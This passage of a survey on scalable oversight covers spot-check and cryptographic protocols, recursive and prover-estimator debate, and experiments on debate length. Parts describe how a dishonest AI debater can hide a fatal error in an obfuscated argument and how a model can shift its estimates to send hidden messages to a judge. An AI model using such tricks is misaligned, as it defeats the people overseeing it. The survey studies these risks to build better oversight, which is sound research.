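Barbara, Chiesa and Guan's 2025 impossibility result is closer to the payroll case because, as Chen, Kalai and Xi describe it, it concerns computations whose output can change if a random oracle gives a single wrong answer. Assuming that the prover has limited computing power doesn't help in the payroll case, since the dishonest model doesn't need to compute any more than the honest one.

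The proof that debate reaches PSPACE relativizes, because the debaters narrow their disagreement to a single case that the judge can check with the oracle. The UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, which Chen, Kalai and Xi cite, holds that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

### Claims that a few wrong answers cannot overturn

The argument against single-model protocols relies on a claim whose truth can depend on a single judgment. Chen, Kalai and Xi therefore study claims whose truth value stays the same even if a small share of the judgments change.

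An *oracle circuit* represents the computation. In addition to AND, OR and NOT gates, it has *oracle gates*, which take a question as input and output the human's yes-or-no answer. Suppose the contract has 50 clauses and the company has 200 employees. The circuit then has 10,000 oracle gates, one for each clause and employee, and at each one the engineer judges whether the new program applied that clause correctly to that employee. The other gates count the answers, and the circuit outputs "compliant" if at least 90% are yes.

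A circuit is *ε-robust* if changing up to a fraction ε of the answers never changes its output, whatever the input. (It follows that fewer than 1/ε separate groups of answers can each flip the output, a number related to block sensitivity.) With ε = 1%, the payroll circuit's output must stay the same when up to 100 answers change. A program with 9,500 favorable answers would still pass after 100 changes, but one with 9,050 could fail. The circuit is therefore 1%-robust only if no program ever scores between 8,900 and 9,099.

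Questions can also depend on earlier answers. The engineer might first decide whether a shift counts as Sunday work, and her answer would determine which overtime clause she considers next. Chen, Kalai and Xi call such questions *adaptive* and sort the oracle gates into *d* levels, where a question can depend only on answers from earlier levels. Changing an early answer may therefore change later questions. The definition of robustness assumes that the human answers these new questions correctly, and only direct changes count toward the limit.

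### One message and some spot checks

Suppose the model sends a list of all 10,000 questions and predicts the engineer's answer to each. A computer she trusts checks that, given those answers, the circuit would produce exactly these questions and output "compliant". She then picks 200 questions at random and answers them herself.

If more than 1% of the predictions are wrong, the chance that she finds no error in 200 spot checks is at most 0.99^200, or about 13%. With 1,375 checks, the chance falls to one in a million. If 1% or fewer are wrong, the errors can't change the output of a 1%-robust circuit. The number of spot checks she needs depends on ε but not on the length of the list, so a list of ten million questions would require no more.

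This takes a single message from the model and no follow-up questions. It works for adaptive questions, even against a model with unlimited computing power, because the model can't alter the list after sending it. So if a trusted computer can read the list and run the rest of the circuit, robustness alone gives the engineer most of the possible savings.

Chen, Kalai and Xi take on a harder problem, in which the verifier must do much less computation than the circuit does and can't read the whole list. The rounds in their protocols reduce computing time and communication. This would matter if, for example, the steps between the human's answers took a supercomputer months to run.

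### Checksums and recursion

If the verifier doesn't receive the list, the model can wait to hear which entries she wants and then invent them. When no question depends on an earlier answer, the protocol prevents this as follows:

1. The model and the verifier run an interactive proof of proximity, the kind of protocol in which the verifier looks up only a few entries of a long input. Here the input is the list, and the claim is that its answers make the circuit output "yes". At the end, the verifier knows which entries she needs to look up.
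2. The model sends those entries. A person answers each of the questions, and the verifier rejects if any answer differs from the model's.
3. The model proves that the circuit would really produce these questions. Their wording depends only on the original input, so an ordinary interactive proof is enough.

The entries that pass these checks must match the true list, which the input and the person's judgment determine in advance. If the true output is "no", robustness guarantees that every list within ε of the true one also leads to "no". The true list is then far from every list that leads to "yes", and a proof of proximity rejects in that case.

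The third step fails when questions are adaptive, because an ordinary proof can't cover a calculation that includes human answers. With two levels of questions, another proof of proximity may not be enough to show that the second-level questions follow from the first-level answers, because this part of the calculation may not be robust. Changing a single first-level answer could lead to entirely different second-level questions, even if the final output stays the same. Many slightly wrong lists of first-level answers might therefore pass the proof, and the model could choose among them after learning what the verifier asks to see.

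To rule this out, the model has to send a *checksum* for each level at the start. This is a short string calculated from the list, designed so that two different lists that are both close to the true list can't have the same checksum. For lists of numbers with at most one wrong entry each, two totals are enough to guarantee this: the sum of the entries, and the sum after multiplying each entry by its position. If 100 entries may be wrong, a similar code needs about 200 values.

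The checksum therefore commits the model to at most one list near the true one. The verifier works from the last level to the first. At each level, she uses a new proof of proximity to check the questions she has just examined and to confirm that the lists match their checksums. At the first level, the questions depend only on the input, and an ordinary proof completes the check.

The results below are from Chen, Kalai and Xi. *D* is the depth of the circuit (the length of its longest chain of gates), and *n* is the length of the input. The counts leave out logarithmic factors and the extra work needed to make the error very small.

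| What the protocol assumes | Rounds | Calls to the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Robust circuit, no question depends on another answer | *D* | 1/ε |
| Robust circuit with *d* levels of questions | *dD* | *d*/ε |
| Robust circuit, and a prover that cannot break cryptography | Constant | 1/ε |
| Oracle that is a low-degree polynomial, and a prover that cannot break cryptography | log *n* | 1 |

The number of rounds grows with depth because the proofs work through the circuit layer by layer. A circuit of depth 100 with five levels of questions would need about 500 rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. Computers could handle nearly all of this exchange. The person's answers affect it only by ending it if the model got one wrong, so she could give them all in one sitting at the end.

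The verifier can also shorten the messages by having the person answer more questions. In the first two protocols, one part of the communication grows in proportion to ε times the number of questions in the circuit. A 1%-robust circuit is also 0.1%-robust, so the verifier can run the protocol with ε = 0.1%. That part of the communication then shrinks by a factor of ten, but the person has to answer ten times as many questions.

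### A constant number of rounds through cryptography

The number of rounds no longer depends on the circuit if the model can't break a cryptographic *hash function*. This function turns data of any length into a short string, and finding two inputs that give the same string should be infeasible.

The model hashes every entry in its list, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one string, the *root*, is left. It sends the root to the verifier. Later it can reveal any entry together with the hashes that connect it to the root, about 14 of them for a list of 10,000 entries. To reveal an entry that differs from the original, the model would have to find two inputs with the same hash. The root therefore commits the model to the whole list before the verifier picks which entries to check, and she doesn't have to read the others.

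The model must still prove that it knows a list that matches the root and makes the circuit output "yes". Chen, Kalai and Xi use a method that Joe Kilian published in 1992. The verifier chooses a hash function, and the prover writes a proof of the kind the PCP theorem provides and sends its root. The verifier then picks a few positions, and the prover reveals them. These four messages make two rounds. The human's answers are already part of the list, so it doesn't matter that the PCP theorem fails for computations with an oracle.

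Silvio Micali showed how to remove the remaining interaction. The prover applies a hash function to the root and uses the result to choose the positions, so it can send everything in one message. The security analysis treats the hash function as if it were random. Chen, Kalai and Xi note that protocols derived from these are already widely used.

Protocols of this kind are called *arguments* rather than proofs because they have only *computational soundness*, which holds against provers that run in polynomial time. This is weaker than *statistical soundness*, which holds against every prover, however much it can compute. A prover with unlimited computing power could search until it found two inputs with the same hash, which must exist because there are more possible inputs than possible hashes.

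Computational soundness may be enough for overseeing an actual AI model. However, the model might find a weakness in the hash function, as researchers did with the once-popular MD5.

Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum proved in 2016 that statistically sound proofs can check polynomial-time computations that use little memory in a constant number of rounds, without cryptography. But their theorem applies only to computations with an explicit description, so an overseer would still have to check the human answers in some other way.

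The last protocol in the table needs only one oracle call and doesn't require a robust circuit. However, it assumes the oracle can answer at points like 17, which a person can't do. Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest it could work for a database such as the web, because any database can be extended to a low-degree polynomial. Someone the verifier trusts would first have to process the whole database to provide the polynomial's extra values.

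### Does human oversight meet these conditions?

Chen, Kalai and Xi argue that robustness is a natural condition because people make mistakes. If a few different human answers would change a conclusion, they say, the conclusion doesn't mean much. Their argument is plausible for an overall quality score, but not for many safety claims. For example, a payroll program with one hidden instruction to send money to an outside account is unacceptable, even if every other line is fine.

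The circuit for the paper's opening example isn't robust. In that example, a language model writes a long legal contract, and a human would have to confirm that every passage is correct. If the contract has 500 passages, all correct, changing the verdict on any one of them changes the result.

They suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, such as by taking a majority vote among several people. Suppose 21 people could judge each of the 500 passages, giving 10,500 possible verdicts. Even if all 21 agree on every passage, changing 11 verdicts on a single passage would flip the result. The circuit therefore tolerates at most 10 changes, or one verdict in 1,050. With ε = 1/1,050, the cryptographic protocol's 2/ε spot checks require 2,100 verdicts.

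That is far fewer than 10,500, so the method saves work if the overseer wants 21 opinions on every passage anyway. But one person could judge every passage once with 500 verdicts. Adding more people doesn't bring the spot checks below 500, because the total number of verdicts grows as fast as the number needed to flip a passage. Broader questions, such as whether a given half of the contract contains any error, would be more robust, since one bad passage would affect many answers. But the person would have to read half the contract to answer each one.

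Robustness does protect against some human errors. If the person is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions, the circuit still gives the same output as it would with correct answers. But a systematic misunderstanding, such as the engineer's about night shifts, could easily affect more than 1% of her answers.

The honest model also has to predict people almost perfectly. In the cryptographic protocol, the verifier rejects if even one spot check fails. A model that predicts each of the engineer's answers with 99% accuracy would pass 200 checks only about 13% of the time, assuming its errors are independent. The engineer could allow some mismatches, but then the circuit has to tolerate clearly more errors than an honest model makes, and she needs more checks to distinguish an honest model from one that makes too many errors.

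The protocols also require the verifier to have a short description of the circuit before questioning starts. A checklist that applies the same 50 clauses to every employee meets this requirement. It's much harder to meet for a question like "Is this research plan safe?", since nobody knows in advance which questions to ask or how to combine the answers. The model could propose a circuit, but a dishonest one might leave out the question that would expose it, so the engineer would have to judge the circuit too.

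Chen, Kalai and Xi acknowledge that their verifier knows which computation she wants and lacks only the resources to run it. They leave open how to verify tasks that the overseer doesn't know how to do. They report no experiments. They leave it to future work to determine which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough and whether the protocols can run efficiently in practice.

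## When do extra levels of questioning fail or cost too much?

Cross-examination requires Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. But an AI model may reach its answer through shortcuts it learned in training, and an argument that a person could follow may be too long to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes a natural fix, *recursive debate*, in which Alice spells out only the parts that Bob disputes.

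Suppose Alice defends the payroll rewrite with 1,000 steps that both models understand but the engineer doesn't. Each step would expand into 1,000 smaller ones that the engineer could judge, for a total of a million. In a recursive debate, Bob names one of the original 1,000 steps, Alice expands only that one, and Bob names one of the smaller steps for the engineer to judge. Alice writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. More levels can reduce the work further. With six levels and ten sub-claims per claim, the full argument still ends in a million small claims, but the debate covers only 60 claims.

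These savings depend on Bob choosing the branch that contains the error. The theorem that debate reaches PSPACE assumes he has unlimited computing power, which would always let him find that branch. A real model may detect that Alice is wrong but be unable to identify the branch with the error.

### Errors that neither model can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe debates about physics problems in which both the debaters and the judges were people. They found that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. They call this an *obfuscated argument*.

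Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible divisors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and says that none contains a divisor. Bob knows that one of these ten statements is false. If he could reliably tell which one, he could repeat the process until he had factored the number, which would defeat a widely used kind of encryption.

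Alice can use a similar trick on ordinary questions. Suppose she wants to defend the false claim that the new program pays everyone correctly. She picks another statement that could easily be true or false, such as "the program handles night shifts correctly", and makes two sub-claims:

1. The program handles night shifts correctly.
2. If the program handles night shifts correctly, it pays everyone correctly.

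Exactly one of these two sub-claims is false. The first is false if the program gets night shifts wrong, and otherwise the second is. If neither model can determine whether the program gets them wrong, Bob can only guess. Alice can then split each sub-claim in the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time. After 20 levels there are about a million small claims, and exactly one is false. Each added level halves Bob's chance of reaching the false claim, so longer questioning makes Alice's lie harder to catch.

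The judge can't reject every argument of this kind, because honest arguments can look the same. When an honest Alice gives a long argument in which every step has to hold, a dishonest Bob can claim that it contains an error he can't find. If the judge checks a few steps, she will find them all correct in the honest argument and almost certainly all correct in the obfuscated one too.

Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments about the physics problems. One had around 30 sub-questions when less than half of it had been expanded. On the lowest-level sub-questions, the two sides differed by at most about 100% against 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. Honest arguments get this long because experts rely on concepts and intuitions that they can't quickly justify to a layperson.

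This evidence consists of worked examples. The researchers did not measure how often obfuscation succeeds or systematically test whether other experts could find the errors. They also doubt that the RSA example would be a problem in practice, since an honest debater could explain that errors in a short proof are easier to find than the factors of a huge number. The physics arguments had no such obvious difference.

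Barnes and Christiano conclude that debaters who run in polynomial time can establish only claims in MA, the class of claims that a verifier can check using one written proof and random coins. So in the worst case, extra levels of questioning add nothing to a single document that the judge can spot-check. Barnes and Christiano would trust a longer argument only if random checks would probably expose an error, either because the argument is small or because its conclusion holds unless it contains many errors.

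A dishonest debater could also waste levels in a simpler way, by returning to the same question again and again. When chance decided which debater chose the next branch, this meant the debate might never end. A new rule required debaters to give up a small part of their score to choose a branch, and the debate ended when neither was willing to do so.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a test of whether Alice could know what she claims. In the factoring example, Bob multiplies two primes he picked himself, so he knows the divisors, and asks a fresh copy of Alice which range contains one. If the copy can't find it, Alice had no basis for her claims about RSA-2048 either. The test works only if Bob can invent similar problems with known answers and Alice can't tell them from the real ones. For some problems built on cryptographic hash functions, nobody can efficiently produce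 even one solved example.

### Estimating errors instead of finding them

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* changes Bob's job. He no longer has to find the error, only to estimate how likely each sub-claim is to be true. A code reviewer can often do this for a messy program without having found the bug. Each level of *prover-estimator debate* has three steps:

1. Alice, the prover, splits the current claim into *q* sub-claims.
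2. Bob, the estimator, assigns a probability to every combination of true and false sub-claims, which also gives a probability for each sub-claim by itself.
3. Alice picks one sub-claim for the next level and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.

Alice earns points when Bob's estimates at the next level move in the direction she predicted, and loses points when they move the other way. At the last level, human judgment replaces Bob's next estimate. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if a random draw from Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer to the main question.

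Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten sub-claims, and neither model can tell which one is false. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice has to pick one, and it is probably true, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If Alice hides the error again at the next level, he is off by about one point. She earns very little from his mistakes, and Bob can deny her the starting reward by giving her main answer a low probability.

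An honest Alice needs protection too, because Bob could give low probabilities to true claims. If he does, he must either contradict his earlier estimates at some level or disagree with the human at the end. Because the stakes rise at every level, Alice then wins more than she has lost in total.

This works only if small errors about the sub-claims can't add up to a large error about the claim. Suppose a conclusion needs all of 100 sub-claims to be true, and they are. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be it. He is then off by only one percentage point on each sub-claim, but his answer implies that the conclusion is certainly false. To exclude such cases, the theorem requires each step to be *ρ-stable*, meaning that if each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. In the example, ρ is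 100.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which caused an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 revision corrects the error by using the separate probability of each sub-claim.

With *d* levels, an honest Alice who knows the answers to all her sub-claims can expect a total reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever Bob does. If she answers only a share *s* of the questions correctly, a suitable Bob can limit her average reward to *s*/ρ^(*d*+1), plus an error η that shrinks as he does more computation. Honesty therefore earns a higher reward, but with ρ = 4 and five levels, the difference between always telling the truth and always lying is only about 1/4,096.

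The conversation itself is short. It takes two messages per level and three more at the start and end, so ten levels need 23 messages, and a person judges only the last claim. Bob's computation is the expensive part. By the bound in the proof, it grows in proportion to

*q* × 8^*q* × *n* × *d*² / η²,

where *n* is the length of the input and each step of the computation may consult Alice's model. A whole debate costs *d* times as much. The factor 8^*q* is 512 for three sub-claims and about a billion for ten, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time. The error η also has to be smaller than the reward for honesty. With ρ = 4, this means that 1/η² must be above 16 million for five levels, and each further level multiplies it by 16. These are upper limits, and a trained model might need much less.

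Training also takes many debates. If Bob picked branches at random in an ordinary recursive debate, he would find a single hidden error in about one of every *q*^*d* debates. Prover-estimator debate needs about ρ^*d* debates to produce a useful training signal, far fewer than *q*^*d* if the steps are stable.

The theorem proves that a good enough Bob exists, but gives no practical way to find him. The proof constructs Bob by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers, which nobody has. Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's, so the paper recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. The guarantee applies only to Alice's average over many questions, so she could still get away with lying on a few of them.

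If Alice can find only unstable arguments, Bob can defeat her even when she is right. An overseer would then reject some correct answers, but instability would not help dishonest arguments succeed.

### What each level costs

In October 2026, Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. It covers the same kinds of problem as prover-estimator debate, but Bob doesn't have to estimate probabilities. He only needs to understand how Alice's conclusion depends on her sub-claims.

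Suppose Alice claims that a shift starting at 11 p.m. on Saturday counts as Sunday work. The engineer will accept this if most of the company's 99 past rulings on such shifts support it, and Alice says that 66 of them do. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 rulings support it, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't need to know which rulings she has misrepresented. If he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, slightly better than one in four, of finding one. The paper uses the same proportions in an example about published research.

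If Alice had said that only 50 of the 99 rulings supported her, a single false one would overturn the majority, and Bob would have a 1 in 50 chance of picking it.

To handle other kinds of argument, Bob gives each sub-claim a weight. Any set of errors that would reverse the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1, and Bob keeps the sum of all the weights as small as possible. This minimum sum is the *fractional block sensitivity*, or sensitivity for short, and it equals the ρ in the definition of stability. For the 66 rulings, Bob gives each a weight of 1/17, because reversing the majority takes at least 17 errors. The sensitivity is 66/17, or about 4.

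At each level of the debate:

1. Alice splits the claim and says which sub-claims are true.
2. Bob calculates the sensitivity. If it is above a limit set in advance, Alice loses immediately.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with heavier ones more likely, and the debate continues there.

At the last level, a person judges the remaining claim. Whenever Alice defends a false claim, her false sub-claims have a total weight of at least 1, so Bob picks one with probability at least 1/ρ. He has to pick a false sub-claim at every level to expose the lie, so a single debate exposes it with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*.

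If the meaning of each ruling depended on 99 further pieces of evidence in the same way, Bob would follow the lie through both levels about once in 16 debates. The table gives the number of debates needed to catch a well-hidden lie once on average:

| How each claim depends on its sub-claims | Sensitivity | 2 levels | 5 levels | 10 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three are enough, and Alice says all three are true | 1.5 | 2 | 8 | 58 |
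| Majority of 99, and Alice says 66 are true | About 4 | 16 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| Majority of 99, and Alice says 50 are true | 50 | 2,500 | 312,500,000 | 9.8 × 10^16 |
| All 99 must be true | 99 | 9,801 | 9.5 billion | 9 × 10^19 |

The last row also gives the number of claims at the bottom of an argument with 99 sub-claims per claim, so it shows how much work checking everything would take. Five levels are manageable in the first two rows but infeasible in the others, even though the debate takes only ten messages in every case. The number of levels an overseer can use therefore depends on how easily an error in the sub-claims can overturn each conclusion.

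With enough debates to catch the lie once on average, the overseer would still miss it about a third of the time. To catch it with 99% probability, the overseer needs about 4.6 times as many debates, or about 4,700 for five levels at sensitivity 4.

The protocol as written requires one human judgment per debate. At a minute each, the million debates for ten levels would take the engineer almost nine working years. If Bob could predict her answers well, she could avoid most of this work, because he could concede whenever he expected her to agree with Alice. But the models would still have to carry out all the debates.

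The calculation also assumes that the engineer never makes a mistake. If 1% of her judgments were wrong at random, an honest Alice would lose 1% of five-level debates and a lying Alice would lose about 1.1%. Telling them apart with 99% reliability would then take roughly 245,000 debates instead of 4,700.

The new protocol gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. Bob can use the same strategy against any Alice, and it works on each question, not only on average. An honest Alice always wins if she knows the right answers and how to split the claim while staying below the sensitivity limit.

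### Why a better protocol can't avoid the cost

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that no other protocol can do much better on the same argument. Suppose every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ. A checker who is wrong with probability at most ε must then look up at least

(1 − 2ε) × ρ^*d*

human answers. For five levels at sensitivity 4 and an error of 1%, this is 1,004 answers. The bound holds even if the checker can see the full structure of the argument, choose each question after hearing the last answer, and talk to Alice as much as she likes.

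In the rulings example, Alice can hide her lie in the 17 rulings the checker is least likely to look into. Within each of those, she can falsify the 17 pieces of evidence the checker is least likely to examine. Each level cuts the checker's chance of finding an error by another factor of about four, and asking the questions in a cleverer order doesn't help.

The count includes human answers that Bob predicts, so it is consistent with the result that cross-examination needs only one human judgment. In cross-examination, Bob predicts the answers for the entire argument, which he can't do when the argument is large.

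The bound also depends on three conditions: the claims at the bottom all involve different questions, Alice keeps to the same way of splitting the argument (another way might be less sensitive), and human judgment is a black box. Sum-check avoids this kind of limit because it works with a formula, but the paper considers it implausible that anyone could do the same with human judgment, which would require "reading the code" behind it. The paper leaves open whether some weaker assumption about human judgment could help, or whether Bob could exploit Alice's limited computing power.

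### Claims that a single error can overturn

Extra levels don't reduce the number of debates needed when every part of an argument has to be correct. Suppose Alice claims that none of the program's 40,000 lines sends money to an outside account. If she splits the program into 200 files of 200 lines each, each of the two levels has a sensitivity of 200, and catching one bad line takes about 200 × 200, or 40,000, debates. With five levels, she could split it into 10, 10, 10, 10 and 4 parts, but the product is still 40,000, so the engineer gains nothing over having someone check every line.

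A single debate would be enough if Bob could find the bad line himself. So for claims like this, extra levels help only if Bob can locate the error, and an obfuscated argument prevents him from doing that.

Both papers defend the restriction to less sensitive arguments by arguing that human judgments are uncertain, much as Chen, Kalai and Xi defend robustness. The same objection applies, since a single mistake can invalidate a security review or a mathematical proof. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that models could give machine-checkable proofs of mathematical sub-claims and use debate for the rest. It isn't known how many of the claims that matter for oversight can be divided this way.

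The robustness condition for checking a single model without debate leads to a similar limit. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* shows that a circuit that tolerates errors in 1% of its human answers has a sensitivity of at most 100. The sensitivity can be lower, because errors in some answers may matter less than errors in others.

### Long exchanges can carry hidden messages

Even when a long debate reaches the right verdict, it gives the models more opportunities to influence the judge in other ways. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe. The model could choose evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage, although nobody asked about the cause.

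In the version of cross-examination where human answers are random, Alice estimates a probability at each step. Bob can object to an estimate, but a small error isn't enough for him to win. Alice can therefore shift every estimate slightly upward to signal one hidden message, or slightly downward to signal another. These shifts barely affect her chance of winning, which is what the rules reward.

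How far Alice can safely shift depends on *K*, which limits how much small changes in individual judgments can change the final answer. For *K* = 1, any shift below 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points, is safe. If Bob is honest, Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the computation itself outputs "yes".

One such shift reveals almost nothing, but the information adds up over the debate. Holland and colleagues prove that it grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift, until the judge could in principle recover most of the message. At a shift of 1/2,400, that product reaches 1 after about 5.8 million steps. The theorem assumes that no step is nearly certain to come out one way, since such steps leave little room for a signal. The theorem concerns what someone could extract from the transcript, and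 doesn't show that a human judge would notice the message or change her mind because of it.

A penalty for inaccurate estimates might not stop Alice, because she might value sending the hidden message more than avoiding the penalty. Holland and colleagues instead let Bob object when her estimates over a recent stretch of steps are too high or too low on average. If the stretch covers *W* steps and *K* is 1, a constant shift of 1/(150√*W*) or more in her estimates leaves her with at most a 1 in 150 chance of winning. An honest Alice defending a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time.

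With *W* = 10,000, this catches shifts of 1/15,000. Alice could still use smaller shifts, but she would need at least 39 times as many steps to reveal as much as she could with a shift of 1/2,400. However, the verifier has to check 10,000 steps instead of one when Bob objects. Holland and colleagues also mention limiting the length of the exchange, but they do not analyze how that would affect the verdict's accuracy.

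## Do judges decide more accurately when there are more rounds?

The theorems about debate assume debaters who always find the best reply and a judge who never makes mistakes. To test real debaters and judges, researchers take questions whose answers they know, have two debaters argue for different answers, and count how often the judge picks the right one. They usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single consultant, a person or model who argues for one answer. In most versions the consultant has to defend a wrong answer about half the time.

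These experiments suggest that judges gain a lot from hearing one good objection but little from further debate. The evidence is thin, though, because most studies fix the length of the debate or let the judge choose it, and few compare the same debates at different lengths.

In most of these studies, a "three-round" debate has six messages, three from each debater, plus any comments from the judge.

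### Letting the judge choose the length

The first studies used hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a text wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Human judges who hadn't read the full text then chose between the answers. The two arguments didn't make the judges more accurate. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a counter-argument from each side, for four messages in all. Judges were still about as accurate without any arguments.

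*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports a better result with open-ended debates. Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges on questions about science fiction stories. The judges saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotes from the story that the software marked as genuine. After each pair of speeches, the judge could ask questions or comment, and then decided whether to continue the debate.

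A judge who gave the right answer a probability of *p* scored log₂ *p*, minus 0.05 for each time she had continued. If she was 80% sure, she could expect another exchange to improve her score only if she expected it to raise the probability of the right answer to about 83%.

The researchers also ran sessions in which GPT-4 took the place of the human experts:

| Who argued | Sessions | Average messages from each expert | Total from experts | Judge's accuracy |
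|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 154 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 84% |
| One person | 96 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 74% |
| Two copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 3.8 | 7.6 | 78% |
| One copy of GPT-4 | 76 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 80% |

Debates between people needed the fewest exchanges and led to the most accurate verdicts. This doesn't show that shorter debates are better, because judges stop when they feel sure, which happens sooner on easy questions. Consultancies with people probably ran longer because judges learned so little from each exchange. Michael and colleagues estimate that a judge gained about 0.01 bits of information per exchange in a consultancy and 0.09 in a debate.

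The debates are described as 68% as long as the consultancies, but this figure seems to count exchanges rather than the amount of text. Two debaters together wrote 1,319 characters per exchange, compared with 1,004 for a single consultant, so a debate gave the judge only about 11% less to read.

The best evidence for longer debates comes from the judges' mistakes. In a quarter of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after the opening statements, before either debater could answer the other. In another 8%, the judge changed their mind and stopped at once, so neither debater could respond to the new reasoning. These two groups total about eight debates. If one more exchange had corrected all eight, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 89%.

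That is an upper limit, since nobody reran those debates. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more exchange only in these two situations, which would add far fewer rounds than lengthening every debate.

The longer format may not explain the improvement over the 2022 studies, because two other things also changed. In the earlier studies, judges could skim the text for 90 seconds but could not ask questions. In the later one, they could ask questions but never saw the text, so they had to rely on the debaters.

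Michael and colleagues also think an open-ended debate changes how the debaters behave. If the judge can always ask for another reply, a debater who lies risks exposure. When everyone knows which message is the last, the debater who writes it can lie without risking a rebuttal. The option to ask for another message could therefore be useful even if the judge never uses it.

### The same debates at different lengths

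Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used similar questions about stories in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, but with models as the debaters. The judges again saw only arguments and verified quotes. In most of the experiments, each debater sent three messages. The researchers considered this the minimum for a real exchange because it lets each side make a case, criticize the other's and defend its own.

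They also varied the length of the debates from one to six messages per debater, on 400 questions, with other models as judges. The judges were most accurate after one or two messages from each side. GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest judge, stayed accurate in the longer debates, but GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after more than two messages per side.

In consultancy, where the judge questions only one model, accuracy instead rose as the exchange got longer. Khan and colleagues suspect that judges deferred less to the consultant as they asked more questions. Judges came to trust both honest and dishonest consultants less, but trust in the dishonest ones must have fallen further, since overall accuracy rose. Longer exchanges still didn't make consultancy as accurate as debate. In the main experiments, GPT-4-Turbo judged correctly 76% of the time after a debate and 54% of the time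 after a consultancy.

Khan and colleagues think longer debates didn't help because the dishonest debater became more persuasive as the debate went on. However, another of their measurements suggests the reverse. To produce strong arguments, they generated 16 versions of each message and had a model choose the most persuasive one. When GPT-4-Turbo chose, its ratings of the dishonest debater's arguments fell from one exchange to the next, while its ratings of the honest debater's arguments rose. It may be that later arguments favor the truth but weaker judges lose track of a long transcript. That would explain both the ratings and why longer debates didn't help, though the study did not test it.

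The debaters also made poor use of the extra messages. Khan and colleagues read every debate in which a human judge chose wrongly, and in 67% of them the honest debater had picked poor quotes. It often repeated a quote from an earlier message when the story contained a better one. More messages can't help if the debaters have run out of good evidence or can't find it.

All of this applies to model judges. The human judges in the study always saw three messages from each debater, so their results don't show what effect a fourth would have had. Of the 16 judges who filled in a questionnaire, 44% said more messages would be useful, and none said they usually made up their minds after the first exchange.

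### When the judge can see everything

In the story experiments, every message could give the judge facts that the judge had no other way to learn. But an overseer often has all the material already and needs help finding what is wrong with it, as the payroll engineer does with her program.

Debate has been less successful in this situation. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues had weaker models judge stronger ones on mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), Kenton's team found that debate improved on consultancy by less than it had in the story experiments, and had weak or no effect where the judge could see all the information.

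Elasky and colleagues tested the effects of debate and debate length using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, decides whether it agrees. Each then speaks twice, without seeing the other's next statement. A weaker model reads everything and decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution with no critic present. Unlike the consultants in the story experiments, it never has to defend an answer it didn't choose.

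The judge's score is *macro-F1*, the average of two F1 scores, one for the verdict "correct" and one for "incorrect". Each F1 score combines how often the judge is right when giving that verdict with how many of the solutions that deserve it receive it. A judge who accepts everything scores badly, even if most solutions are correct.

| Task | Debater and judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate over consultancy | Correct verdicts where the judge did its own checking, consultancy and debate |
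|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | 14.0 points | 99% and 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | 14.0 points | 88% and 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | 15.7 points | 100% and 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | 1.4 points | 82% and 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 points | 67% and 53% |

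The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two differences are not. The size of the gain also depends on the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the first pair's gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 but remained significant.

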